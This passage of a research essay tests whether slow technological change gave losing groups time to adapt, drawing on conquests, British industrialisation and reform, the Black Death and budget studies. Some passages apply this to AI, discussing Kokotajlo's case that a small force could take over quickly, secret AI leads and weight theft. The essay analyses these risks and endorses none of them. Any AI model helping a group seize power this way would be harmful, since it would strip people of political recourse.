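Kokotajlo responds to the objection that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three conquerors coming from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed.

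But there were failures. Besides the defeat at Aden, a Chinese fleet beat a Portuguese squadron in 1522. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with some 400 men, and only four of those who marched inland survived. Dyck describes Pedro de Alvarado's attempt to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire in 1534. Many of his people died in the snow of the Andes, and another Spaniard had got there first. His failure shows little about Inca strength, but it is an attempt at fast conquest that readers seldom hear about.

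There were also failed attempts similar to the later successes. Chinese officials began buying ships and building arsenals in the 1860s, but Japan defeated China in 1895. In 1914 Germany planned to beat France in about six weeks, but the war lasted four years. In 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union with many of the generals who had won in France. It expected to win within months, but it lost.

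The cases show that power can shift within a few years, but they can't show how often fast attempts succeed, because nobody has a full list of the attempts. Kokotajlo's argument about AI requires only that fast shifts can happen, since he claims that a quick takeover by a small force is possible, not that it is likely.

### New technology or sudden contact?

The cases above could show that a technology can overturn power within years of its invention, or that a technology developed slowly in one place can overturn power when it suddenly reaches people who have never faced it. The table lists the age of the main technology in each case and how long adjustment took, counted to the first arrangement that covered most of the people affected. As with cannon and printing, other end dates are defensible.

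| Shift | How long it took | Age of the technology | Known to the losers? | Settlement | Adjustment time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec Empire | 2 years, from 1519 | Centuries | No | 1547, end of the wars as Restall dates them | 28 |
| Inca Empire | 1 year, from 1532 | Centuries | No | 1572, fall of Vilcabamba | 40 |
| Indian Ocean ports | 5 years, from 1510 | Decades, for ships with heavy guns | Guns yes, such ships mostly no | None | No end date |
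| Africa | About 30 years, but weeks or months for many states | 9 years for the Maxim gun in 1893, decades for the rest | Partly | 1960, independence of seventeen countries | About 75, from Berlin |
| Japan | 9 years, from 1868 | Decades | Partly, from the 1850s | 1889, constitution | 21 |
| France | 6 weeks in 1940 | 24 years, for the tank | Yes | 1946, constitution | 6 |
| Atomic bomb | Days in August 1945 | Under 7 years from the discovery of fission | No | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 |

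Sudden contact explains most of the shifts in the table. Guns, ships and steel had developed elsewhere over centuries, but Mexicans and Peruvians met them all at once, so for them the shift was fast even though the technology was old. Only the bomb is clearly a case of a new technology shifting power quickly, though the Maxim gun comes close. France fits neither pattern, since both sides knew the tank well. It shows that a rival can gain a decisive lead by organising familiar tools better.

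If sudden contact is what matters, a technology on open sale should be less dangerous than a secret one, because the weaker side can see it, buy it and copy it, as Menelik and the Japanese reformers did. A few AI developers could still leave everyone else as ignorant as societies once separated by an ocean, by keeping their best systems to themselves while those systems improved faster than outsiders could learn about them. Japan adapted with fifteen years' notice and finished goods to import, but it is unknown whether any country could adapt with one or two years' notice.

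If a technology can overturn the balance of power within a few years, the atomic bomb is the closest precedent, and it is less alarming than it first looks. The United States built the bomb in secret and was far ahead of every other country, but its monopoly lasted only four years and the Soviet Union remained a major power. Part of the reason was that each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium, so the Americans had too few to settle much by force. Developers can copy an AI system as fast as they can find computers to run it on, which might let them turn a lead into power sooner. Easy copying also means that a thief could take the whole system at once, whereas Soviet spies could bring home only designs for bombs that their country then had to build.

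## Why did reform in Britain trail industrialisation by decades?

Britain industrialised first, with machines its own people had invented. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine and James Watt an improved steam engine. Most working men in the towns got the vote in 1867, farm labourers got it in 1884, and the first old-age pensions came in 1909. If slow change gives people time to respond, British workers had plenty, so their case is a good test of the premise that time helped the people who lost power.

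### Wages and output

The economic historian Robert Allen coined the phrase "Engels' pause" for the decades when British industry grew but workers gained little. It refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in an 1845 book. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

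In Allen's account, the owners of capital gained most during the pause in wage growth. Their share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to around half. The new machinery increased demand for factories, equipment and housing, which extra workers could not easily replace, so profits rose. Owners invested part of their profits, and by about 1850 the country had enough capital for wages to grow in line with productivity. Rapid population growth prolonged the pause because every additional worker needed equipment. When Allen removes that growth from his model, the pause disappears.

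Estimates of real wage growth depend heavily on the price index used. Allen's figure of 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein's series. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports growth of 46.5 per cent over the same years using Gregory Clark's series, and 35 per cent using one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Allen replies that Clark improved some parts of the index and made others worse, and that even Clark's series shows a pause in wage growth.

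Crafts accepts the lower wage figures but disputes the rest of the account. He corrects the rise in output per worker to 39 per cent. With newer data, he finds that in the fifty years to 1820 output per worker rose by only 16 per cent and the real wage by 12 per cent, with little change in labour's share of income. Cotton cloth and other British products were getting cheaper compared with the things workers bought, so an employer might have to sell more cloth to pay a wage that bought little more food. Profits did take a larger share of income, but mostly at the expense of landlords.

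Both historians agree that the average worker's living standard rose slowly for about sixty years. They disagree about whether owners took the gains or there were few gains to take. If Crafts is right, no early reform could have redistributed much, because output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year before 1830. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites Crafts's finding that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, which would put the first Reform Act, in 1832, near the start of the steam age.

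Industrialisation took generations, but averages hide how quickly pay fell in some trades. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, so many people who had spun at home took up weaving. Weavers' average pay then fell by more than half, from 240 pence a week in 1806 to under 100 in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. Prices also fell after 1815, so the loss in purchasing power was smaller. One power loom could do the work of ten to twenty handweavers, but in 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and some 240,000 handloom weavers. Much of the early fall therefore came from too many people entering the trade, and power looms later ended any hope of recovery.

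In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machines did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book, conceding that machines could make part of the population "redundant".

### What Parliament did

Weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage in 1808, and MPs refused. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote then, and Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no MPs of their own. From 1811 textile workers known as Luddites broke machines across the Midlands and the north, and the government sent about 12,000 troops in response. In 1813 and 1814 Parliament repealed old laws on wages and apprenticeship that skilled workers had been trying to enforce.

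In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 people, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

| Year | Event | Result for workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1811–16 | Luddites break machines | Death penalty for machine-breaking from 1812 |
| 1819 | Peterloo | New limits on public meetings and the radical press |
| 1832 | Reform Act | Seats for industrial cities, and votes for men of some property, but few workers qualify |
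| 1833 | Factory Act | Shorter hours for children in textile mills, with inspectors to enforce them |
| 1834 | New Poor Law | Harsher terms for poor relief, often inside a workhouse |
| 1838–48 | Chartism, a mass campaign for votes for all men | Parliament rejects its petitions |
| 1846 | Repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports | Cheaper food in time |
| 1867 | Second Reform Act | Votes for most working men in towns |
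| 1871 | Trade Union Act | Legal protection for unions, though most picketing stays illegal until 1875 |
| 1884 | Third Reform Act | Votes for most farm labourers and miners |
| 1906–11 | Welfare laws | School meals, pensions, minimum wages in a few trades, sickness and unemployment insurance |

Some groups waited much longer than others for reform. If the Luddite attacks of 1811 mark the point when factory owners had visibly gained the upper hand, manufacturers waited 21 years for seats in Parliament that matched their wealth. Town workers waited 56 years for the vote, and farm labourers waited 73. Women, who did much of the work in the cotton mills, could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918.

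The political response also often went against workers. The reformed Parliament passed the New Poor Law only two years after the Reform Act, and anger at it drew many people into Chartism. Knowable Magazine lists the Reform Act, the Factory Act and the repeal of the Corn Laws as evidence that England learned from the weavers' collapse, but it omits the New Poor Law, which is evidence against that view.

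Wages began to rise with productivity around 1840, more than 25 years before most town workers could vote, so workers can't have ended Engels' pause by winning the vote. Cheaper food after 1846 may have helped, although Allen thinks the growth of capital mattered far more.

### The fear of revolution

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the small group controlling Parliament gave votes to people who wanted to tax it because it wanted to prevent a revolution and had no other promise that people would believe. Poor people can rarely organise a revolt. When they can, the elite could offer them money, but it would have no reason to keep paying once the threat had passed. The vote lasts longer because it lets poorer people influence taxes and spending even when a revolt is unlikely.

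An invented example shows why the threat of revolt has to be occasional to force lasting reform. Suppose a revolution would make each worker £10 a year better off for good, and the elite can afford to pay each worker at most £50 in any one year. If workers can threaten a revolt every second year, the elite can pay them up to £25 a year on average, which is more than they would gain from a revolution. If they can threaten one only once in ten years, the average is at most £5, so workers who think about the long run would do better to revolt while they have the chance. To prevent that, the elite has to offer something permanent.

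On this theory, reform had to wait until workers could frighten the elite and the elite expected sharing power to harm it less than using soldiers. The theory fits the years before 1830 less well. The Luddites and the crowds of 1819 frightened the government, but it responded with troops and new criminal laws. Threats were not enough to bring reform while the elite was united and its soldiers obeyed orders.

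By 1830 the elite was divided. The Tories, who had governed since 1807, had fallen out, and the Whigs formed a government that November under Earl Grey. Grey had long favoured giving votes to men of property and seats to the industrial cities. He told the House of Lords that his principle was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". That July a revolution had removed the French king, and from August farm labourers had rioted across southern England in the largest rural revolt of the period.

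### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

The Swing rioters broke threshing machines, burned haystacks and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". They were protesting mainly against low wages and unemployment and had little to do with the campaign for parliamentary reform. The riots peaked in November 1830, between two general elections. The second, in April to June 1831, was in effect a referendum on Grey's reform bill.

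Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test the theory. They mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies, and checked whether constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards the Whigs and their Radical allies. These two groups won 42.9 per cent of the seats in the average constituency in 1830 and 56.6 per cent in 1831.

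Aidt and Franck's simplest comparison allows for earlier election results, how MPs had voted on reform, the power of local patrons and the local economy. Each extra riot nearby goes with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of seats. Constituencies had 9.5 riots nearby on average, which works out at about 4.5 points, or a third of the national rise, though Aidt and Franck put it at about half. They also compared constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none. In that comparison, riots raised the reformers' share by about 14 points where they happened, enough to explain roughly three-quarters of the national rise.

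Rioting might also have been more common in places whose politics were already changing for some unrecorded reason. The riots started near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the main roads, so Aidt and Franck used the walking time from Sevenoaks to predict the number of riots in each constituency. The roads were there long before the election, so its result could not have affected the walking times. This method gives an estimate of 2.53 points per riot, about five times the simple estimate.

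That figure is probably too high. Multiplied by 9.5 riots, it comes to 24 points, more than the whole rise of 13.7 points, which would mean the reformers were set to lose seats without the riots. Walking time from Kent may also capture other influences, such as news from London. Aidt and Franck allow for each constituency's links with London, but when they add latitude and longitude, walking time no longer predicts the riots well.

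The riots very probably helped the reformers win in 1831, though by an uncertain amount. Other checks support this, since riots did not predict the results of the 1826, 1830 or 1835 elections, and riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect in 1831. The authors think Parliament would have been reformed without the riots, but not in 1832. They don't explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform, and the election was only one of five points at which the bill could have failed. The House of Lords rejected it a few months later, and it became law in June 1832 only after riots in northern towns and after the king promised to create new lords if necessary.

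Most of the rioters gained nothing from the Reform Act. The courts hanged 19 of them and transported about 480 to Australia. The Act gave votes to men who occupied buildings worth at least £10 a year in towns and to better-off tenants in the counties, raising the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters feared an alliance between poor rioters and middle-class radicals, and that giving the middle class the vote was enough to prevent it.

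This may have made workers wait longer. More than a million people signed the Chartists' petition of 1839 and over three million signed another in 1842, but by then the middle class was largely on the government's side. When the Chartists met in London in 1848, tens of thousands of volunteers signed up as special constables to keep order. The Chartists were much better organised than the farm labourers of 1830, yet they won no extension of the vote at the time.

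The threat of revolution seems to have mattered in other countries too. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats led to pre-emptive reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

### Petitions, sewers and party advantage

MPs who voted on the bill in March 1831, before the election, behaved differently from the voters. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compare the MPs' votes with unrest in the areas they represented. Rural riots made no difference, perhaps because most MPs spent the winter in London. Riots in towns seemed to win votes for the bill, but when they consider rioting alongside peaceful meetings and petitions for reform, only the meetings and petitions still have a clear effect. MPs from counties due to gain seats were also more likely to vote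 for the bill, apparently out of self-interest. The bill passed its main vote by 302 to 301, so any of these influences could have decided the result.

Another explanation is that part of the elite wanted more voters for its own reasons. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, as Aidt and Franck summarise them, argue that elites widened the vote to shift public money from favours for particular people to public goods such as clean water and sewers. Suppose a town council has £1,000 to spend on either favours or a sewer worth £10 to each resident. If 20 votes win an election, a politician can offer each supporter £50 in favours, which is worth more to them than the sewer. If it takes 500 votes, the same money comes to only £2 each, so the sewer is the better offer. Property owners who received no favours would then gain from a larger electorate, even if nobody was threatening them.

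This explanation fits the growing towns, where disease killed both rich and poor people. It also helps to explain why Parliament reformed town councils in 1835. It is less convincing on timing, because most towns built their large waterworks and sewers after 1850, and many waited until the 1870s. It also doesn't explain why landowners in rural seats, who had no need of town sewers, came to support reform in 1831.

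Party competition mattered more in 1867. A Conservative government without a majority passed a wider reform than the one the Liberals had failed to pass the year before, partly to take the credit. Protest helped too. The Reform League, a campaign group for votes for working men, held a meeting in Hyde Park that turned into a fight with the police. Aidt and Franck point out that by the 1860s reform groups and party factions could lead protests, whereas in 1830 farm labourers had no union.

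These organisations grew slowly. Parliament banned workers from combining to raise wages in 1800 and lifted the ban only in 1824. National unions of skilled workers appeared around 1850, the Trades Union Congress first met in 1868, and farm labourers formed a national union in 1872. The Labour Party won 29 seats in the 1906 election, just before the main welfare laws. The state's organisations also developed slowly. Parliament limited the hours of some mill children in 1802 and 1819 but left enforcement to local magistrates and unpaid visitors. It first provided for paid inspectors in the 1833 Act, which began with four for the whole country.

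The slow growth of workers' organisations best explains why the welfare laws came so late. Workers in towns could vote from 1867, but pensions took another forty years, so the vote alone did not guarantee redistribution. Fear of revolution better explains why reform came in 1832. Neither explanation implies that time alone helped workers, since they had to use it to build unions that the law had once banned.

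### What the delay cost, and whether it could have been shorter

Reform came too late to help many of the people who lived through the first decades of industrialisation. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 81 when town workers got the vote in 1867. In the 1840s, life expectancy at birth was in the mid-twenties in Manchester, against about 40 nationally. By the early 1860s, fewer than 10,000 handloom weavers were left in the cotton trade.

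Work by Crafts suggests that workers might have done worse without industry. Britain's population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times its earlier rate. He estimates that in the pre-industrial economy this growth would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent. Industry, rather than the delay in reform, prevented that fall.

Parliament could have acted earlier. It levied an income tax during the wars with France, but abolished it in 1816 and brought it back only in 1842. MPs defeated electoral reform bills in 1810 and 1822. Kishtainy argues that governments now have economic policy tools that they lacked in the early nineteenth century. That is true of central banks and unemployment insurance, but giving workers the right to form unions, lowering the tax on food and hiring a few more factory inspectors required no new economic theory.

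Some of these measures might have done little good. A minimum wage could have made employers buy power looms sooner. Allen's model also implies that wages could not have kept pace with productivity without reducing the profits that paid for new machinery. This is a serious argument against large transfers to workers, but it doesn't apply to repealing the Corn Laws, which mainly moved income from bread buyers to landowners.

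Parliament acted quickly when its voters wanted something. It made machine-breaking a capital crime within months of the first Luddite attacks, and passed the Corn Law of 1815 less than a year after the first peace with France. People without the vote waited longest, so how long adjustment took depended heavily on who could already make demands on Parliament.

Handloom weavers were the clearest example of this delay. They lost most of their pay in about 14 years, but Parliament did not set legal minimum wages until 1909, which was 101 years after the weavers first asked for one. Even at the pace of early nineteenth-century change, the response took about seven times as long as the fall in pay. Parliament began with four trades, including tailoring and chain-making, and by then the handloom weavers had almost disappeared.

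## Do political institutions change steadily or in bursts?

The British Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867, 1884 and 1918, on average once every 29 years, but the pace was uneven. The Chartists campaigned for ten years without winning any extension of the vote, while the first Reform Act went from its first main vote to law in fifteen months. Political scientists disagree about whether institutions usually change this way, with long waits and quick settlements, or through small steps that few people notice. The answer affects what people would lose if technology moved faster.

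### Short periods with long effects

A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are unusually open and have lasting effects on institutions. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier made the idea prominent in their 1991 study of eight Latin American countries. They defined a juncture as a period of significant change that happens differently in different countries and is thought to leave them with different legacies.

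Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. They object to defining it by the change it brings. The period must be short relative to how long its effects last, so a decade may count if it explains something a century later, but not if it explains something one year later. A period can also be critical for one institution, such as the party system, and leave the rest of the constitution unchanged.

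A critical juncture need not produce change, since people may consider a new arrangement and then restore the old one. In earlier work, Capoccia compared European democracies that collapsed between the world wars with others that survived similar crises. If he had studied only the collapses, he could not have told which decisions determined whether a democracy survived.

Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish junctures from tipping points, where pressure grows steadily until it forces a change. The Reform Act of 1832 has features of both. If Aidt and Franck are right that Parliament would have been reformed eventually without the Swing riots, the growth of the towns had made some reform likely, and the events of 1830–32 determined when it happened. But ministers also chose the terms of reform in those years, and most workers then had to wait until at least 1867 for the vote.

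### Why early choices last

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains why such choices are hard to undo. He defines path dependence as a process with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes continuing more rewarding and turning back harder.

Economists illustrate this with an urn that holds one red and one white ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the share of red balls rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the share only to 50.5 per cent. Early draws can therefore settle the long-run mixture.

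Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to positive feedback. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes the four reasons he gives in a later book. Political goals usually require collective action, so people tend to join whichever party or movement others have already joined. Politics has a dense set of institutions, and people build careers and businesses around the existing rules. Those in office can use their authority to increase their advantage over rivals. And politics is so complex and opaque that voters find it hard to tell which arrangement is failing them.

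The third reason matters most here because it explains how new holders of power make their position hard to undo, a process that takes S years. A group that gains power through a new technology can rewrite rules on voting, courts or property, and its opponents then have to beat it under those rules.

Capoccia and Kelemen point out that political outcomes are often decided by powerful people rather than by chance, as in the urn. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where drivers keep left or right at random until one side wins. But in Europe, Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it from Spain to Poland.

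### One plague, two outcomes

The Black Death changed the bargaining power of workers faster than any machine had. The plague reached the Black Sea port of Tana in 1346 and England in 1348. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), estimate that it killed about half the people wherever it struck. The political scientist Rogowski estimates that Europe had lost about two-thirds of its people by about 1420, counting later outbreaks. Either way, far fewer people were left to work the same land.

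Many peasants were serfs, who owed their lord unpaid work and could not leave without his permission. At Eynsham Abbey in England, scarcely two tenants survived the plague, and the abbot gave them better terms after they threatened to leave. In 1351 the English government tried to stop such bargains with the Statute of Labourers, which fixed wages at their pre-plague level and threatened workers with prison if they left an employer early. In 1381 rebels captured most of London in the Peasants' Revolt. The revolt failed and its leader, Wat Tyler, died, but according to Acemoglu and Robinson no government tried to enforce the statute again. Unpaid labour dwindled and wages rose.

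East of the river Elbe, lords took over land after the plague and gradually increased their control over the people who farmed it. Tenants in Mecklenburg owed a few days of unpaid work a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550 and three days a week by 1600. Hungarian lords passed a law requiring one day a week in 1514 and had raised it to three by the end of the century. At Korczyn in Poland, lords paid for all work in 1533, but by 1600 nearly half of it was unpaid.

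Scarcity of labour can either weaken or strengthen lords' control over workers. Workers who are hard to replace can threaten to leave, but a lord also gains more by stopping them. Some historians credited the fall in population with ending feudalism, but Robert Brenner replied that it had not done so in eastern Europe (Acemoglu 2011, lecture slides). Acemoglu and Robinson think small differences decided the outcome. Eastern lords were slightly better organised and held larger estates, while eastern towns were smaller and weaker. Rogowski similarly expects people to resist or promote a change depending on what they stand to gain or lose and how much wealth and power they already have.

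This comparison has two weaknesses. It assumes that the plague killed the same share of people in the east as in the west, as Acemoglu and Robinson believe. If the east lost fewer people, a smaller shock explains part of the difference. The plague also came 150 years too early to be the whole cause, since the unpaid work grew mostly after 1500, when western cities began buying eastern grain in quantity.

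Capoccia and Kelemen complain that large historical studies often trace what happened at a juncture to conditions that existed before it. If the lords' earlier advantages settled the outcome, nobody in 1350 had much of a choice, and the plague does not meet their definition of a critical juncture. It does fit Acemoglu and Robinson's looser definition, a major event that disrupts the existing balance.

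Under any definition, the example counts against the idea that having more time protects the weak. English workers defeated the law against them in about 32 years, counting from the plague to the revolt. Eastern peasants had 250 years and ended up less free.

### What budgets show

In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied punctuated equilibrium, the pattern Rogers saw in military revolutions, to ordinary policy. In their explanation, a legislature can pay attention to only a few subjects at once, so it leaves most of them to specialists, such as officials, committee members and the firms concerned, who adjust existing policy a little each year. Occasionally a subject attracts wide attention and outsiders join the argument. An arrangement that had lasted for decades may then collapse quickly.

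*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* uses American nuclear power as one of its main cases. For over twenty years, a single commission both promoted and regulated the industry, overseen by one friendly congressional committee. Critics then turned public attention to safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the committee in 1977.

A few cases can't show that policy generally works like this, so researchers turned to government budgets, which record thousands of decisions in the same unit. A budget's total can hide large changes within it. Breunig (2006) describes a national budget that rose slightly on average, while funding for energy and environment fell by more than 20 per cent and funding for the foreign and justice ministries rose by 13 per cent.

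If many small, independent influences acted on each budget line, the yearly changes would roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. The budget researchers found more changes close to the average, fewer moderate ones and more extreme ones than that curve predicts. The invented figures below compare 1,000 yearly changes from each distribution. Both sets have the same average and the same standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 percentage points.

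| Distance from the average change | Bell curve | Punctuated pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 383 | 637 |
| 5 to 30 points | 614 | 334 |
| Over 30 points | 3 | 28 |

In the punctuated pattern, tiny changes are much more common, medium-sized ones much rarer, and very large ones about ten times as common. I made the last column by mixing nine parts quiet changes with one part volatile ones, which is roughly how Baumgartner and Jones picture policy-making.

 

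Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, reported this shape in budget changes across Western democracies and described it as a power law. Under a power law, frequency falls by the same factor each time size doubles. If changes of 20 per cent are eight times rarer than changes of 10 per cent, then changes of 40 per cent are eight times rarer again. A bell curve falls much faster, which makes extreme years almost impossible. They found that the strength of the pattern varied with countries' formal institutions, and attributed the common shape to how people and organisations process information.

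Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, questions whether the changes follow a power law in particular. Earlier work had relied largely on the changes forming a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales, but several other curves look nearly straight there too. Fatke fitted a power law to the largest of 204 yearly changes in American federal spending and generated many artificial datasets from it. Depending on the type of spending, between 25 and 62 per cent of these datasets fitted the law worse than the real figures did, so he could not rule it out. But three other curves with long tails fitted about equally well. Because the power law applies only to the largest changes, he had only 48 to 69 observations, hardly enough to choose between the curves.

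Workman and Thomas (2024) report that researchers still disagree about how to measure these tails. The dispute is about how extreme the rare years are, and Fatke still finds that the changes have heavy tails.

A large change in one year's budget may not last. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014), a study of the American budget from 1791 to 2010, finds that spending normally grows along a steady exponential path. Most disturbances push it off that path only temporarily, and only "critical moments" move it permanently to a new level. Counting every jump in spending as an opening for reform would therefore greatly overstate the number of openings.

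### Change without a rupture

Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney argue that large institutional change can happen gradually. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen argue that because written rules are always ambiguous and somebody has to interpret and enforce them, people who can't abolish a rule may still change what it does. They distinguish four ways this happens, following earlier work by Streeck and Thelen.

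| Type of change | What happens | Example | Where they expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones, sometimes slowly | Markets overtaking state control in China | Defenders can't block change, and the rules are clear |
| Layering | Legislators add new rules beside old ones | School vouchers beside neighbourhood schools | Defenders can block repeal, and the rules are clear |
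| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world around them changes | Japan's ruling party leaving rural seats in place as people moved to cities | Defenders can block change, and enforcers have wide discretion |
| Conversion | People put old rules to new uses | The YMCA turning from a religious mission into a community organisation | Defenders can't block change, and enforcers have wide discretion |

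They also cite the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress made the act's equal employment commission weak, more or less deliberately, to get the act passed. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly. The United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world under the same legal framework.

Budget figures are poor evidence against this view because they record decisions. Drift happens when nobody decides anything, so it looks like stability in the figures. Manchester had no MP before 1832, and this mattered more with each new mill, even though Parliament had not changed the town's representation. The Reform Act then corrected part of this drift in a burst. Factory law grew more by layering, from the weak acts of 1802 and 1819 to paid inspectors in 1833. Which theory fits Britain's reforms better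 therefore depends on the law.

### How often the chance to respond would come

If political responses depend on occasional opportunities for change, then responses that took a generation were slow mostly because those opportunities were far apart. A technology that shifts power faster would leave less time for one to arise.

Suppose, as a simplification, that openings come at random, once every 30 years on average. The chance of at least one within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/30). A group losing power over 40 years has a 74 per cent chance of getting an opening before the shift is complete. If the shift takes five years, the chance falls to 15 per cent. If faster technology also triples the frequency of openings, to one every ten years, the chance is still 39 per cent. To get back to 74 per cent, openings would have to come eight times as often, because the shift is eight times as fast.

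Whether faster technology would make bursts of political change more frequent depends on what causes them. Better machines do not make epidemics more frequent, and elections mostly follow a calendar. Wars and disasters can force governments to pass emergency laws at any time. On Baumgartner and Jones's account, though, bursts are not purely random, because problems build up while a legislature attends to other matters. Faster technology should make that pressure build sooner and so produce more frequent bursts. But a legislature's attention is limited, and ten urgent subjects would compete for the same few weeks of debate.

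An opening also helps only those who can use it. *Critical junctures* (Capoccia 2016) examines what decides outcomes at such moments, including new coalitions for reform, battles over ideas and reforms that narrowly fail. Earl Grey had a programme ready when his chance came in 1830, but the farm labourers whose riots helped him had no organisation to press their own demands. If openings came every few years, such groups would have more chances but less time to organise before each one.

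Drift can happen without a political opening. A rule tied to the computation used to train an AI model, for example, can lose force without any legislator voting to weaken it. The faster the technology changes, the sooner such a rule stops working, and its opponents need only block updates to it.

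## What did the extra time actually do?

Slow change did not help the peasants of eastern Europe. If it helped other people, it was because they used the time to learn what a new technology did, copy it, organise, find allies, train officials and raise children who took the technology for granted. Some of these things cannot be rushed, because people take a fixed time to grow up or fall ill. Others need only repeated experience of events such as accidents, strikes or court cases, and would go faster if those events came faster.

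### Learning what a technology does

Robert Fulton started a commercial steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807. As more steamboats ran on American rivers, their boilers kept exploding. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why. The institute reported in 1836. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 but did not pass an effective one, with federal inspectors, until 1852. By then explosions had killed more than 2,500 people.

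Engineers learned from experiments and accidents, so they would have learned sooner with more boats. But the sixteen years between the report and the effective law had little to do with learning. Many politicians doubted that the federal government had any right to interfere with private property, so Congress would not necessarily have acted sooner if engineers had learned faster.

Some harms also take years to appear, no matter how many people use the technology. Millions of men took up cigarettes around the First World War, but lung cancer usually takes two decades or more to develop. The British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. If cigarette sales had grown faster, the proof would have come only a little sooner.

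AI could have slow effects of this kind. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, expect large firms to stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. If they are right, a firm would not run short of experienced staff until its current employees retired, perhaps twenty years later.

### Organising, copying and finding allies

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) expects the people who lose from AI to fight back, and thinks many forecasts wrongly treat them as onlookers. He points out that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the victims of earlier automation. People also act on what they expect. Jedlička borrows the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Movements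 against AI could likewise grow before the technology does most of what their members fear.

One of Jedlička's examples is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. It began about five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and that autumn the writers won a contract limiting how studios could use AI. They responded very quickly, but they already had a union dating back to the 1930s, and the studios still needed them. Jedlička's older examples, the Luddites and the Swing rioters, had no legal union and lost. He uses them only to suggest what may happen again, and they are better evidence that people will resist than that the resistance will succeed.

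New organisations can grow quickly too. Polish workers founded the independent trade union Solidarity in September 1980, and it had nearly ten million members within about a year. Its founders had learned from strikes in 1970 and 1976. Britain's unions took far longer to grow, but Parliament had banned them at first. Organising seems to depend more on experience and legal freedom than on how much time passes.

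How fast rivals can copy a technology depends on what they need to make it. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze and iron, drawing on work by McInnes and colleagues on how technology shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron later armed whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. A village without bronze could have studied the warriors' weapons for centuries and still been unable to make its own. Anyone can copy an AI model in hours once its developer publishes it, as Meta and DeepSeek have done with some of theirs. But running it for a whole country takes chips, buildings and electricity, which take years to provide.

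Alliances can change fastest of all. Britain and the Soviet Union had distrusted each other for more than twenty years, but they signed an agreement on 12 July 1941, three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Germany's naval build-up before the First World War had a slower effect. It began in 1898 and was partly why Britain settled its disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. People can disagree more easily about the threat from a shipbuilding programme than about the threat from an invasion. A rival's gradual gain in computing power would probably be even easier to disagree about, so allies might wait until they understood what the rival could do with it.

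### Training officials and replacing voters

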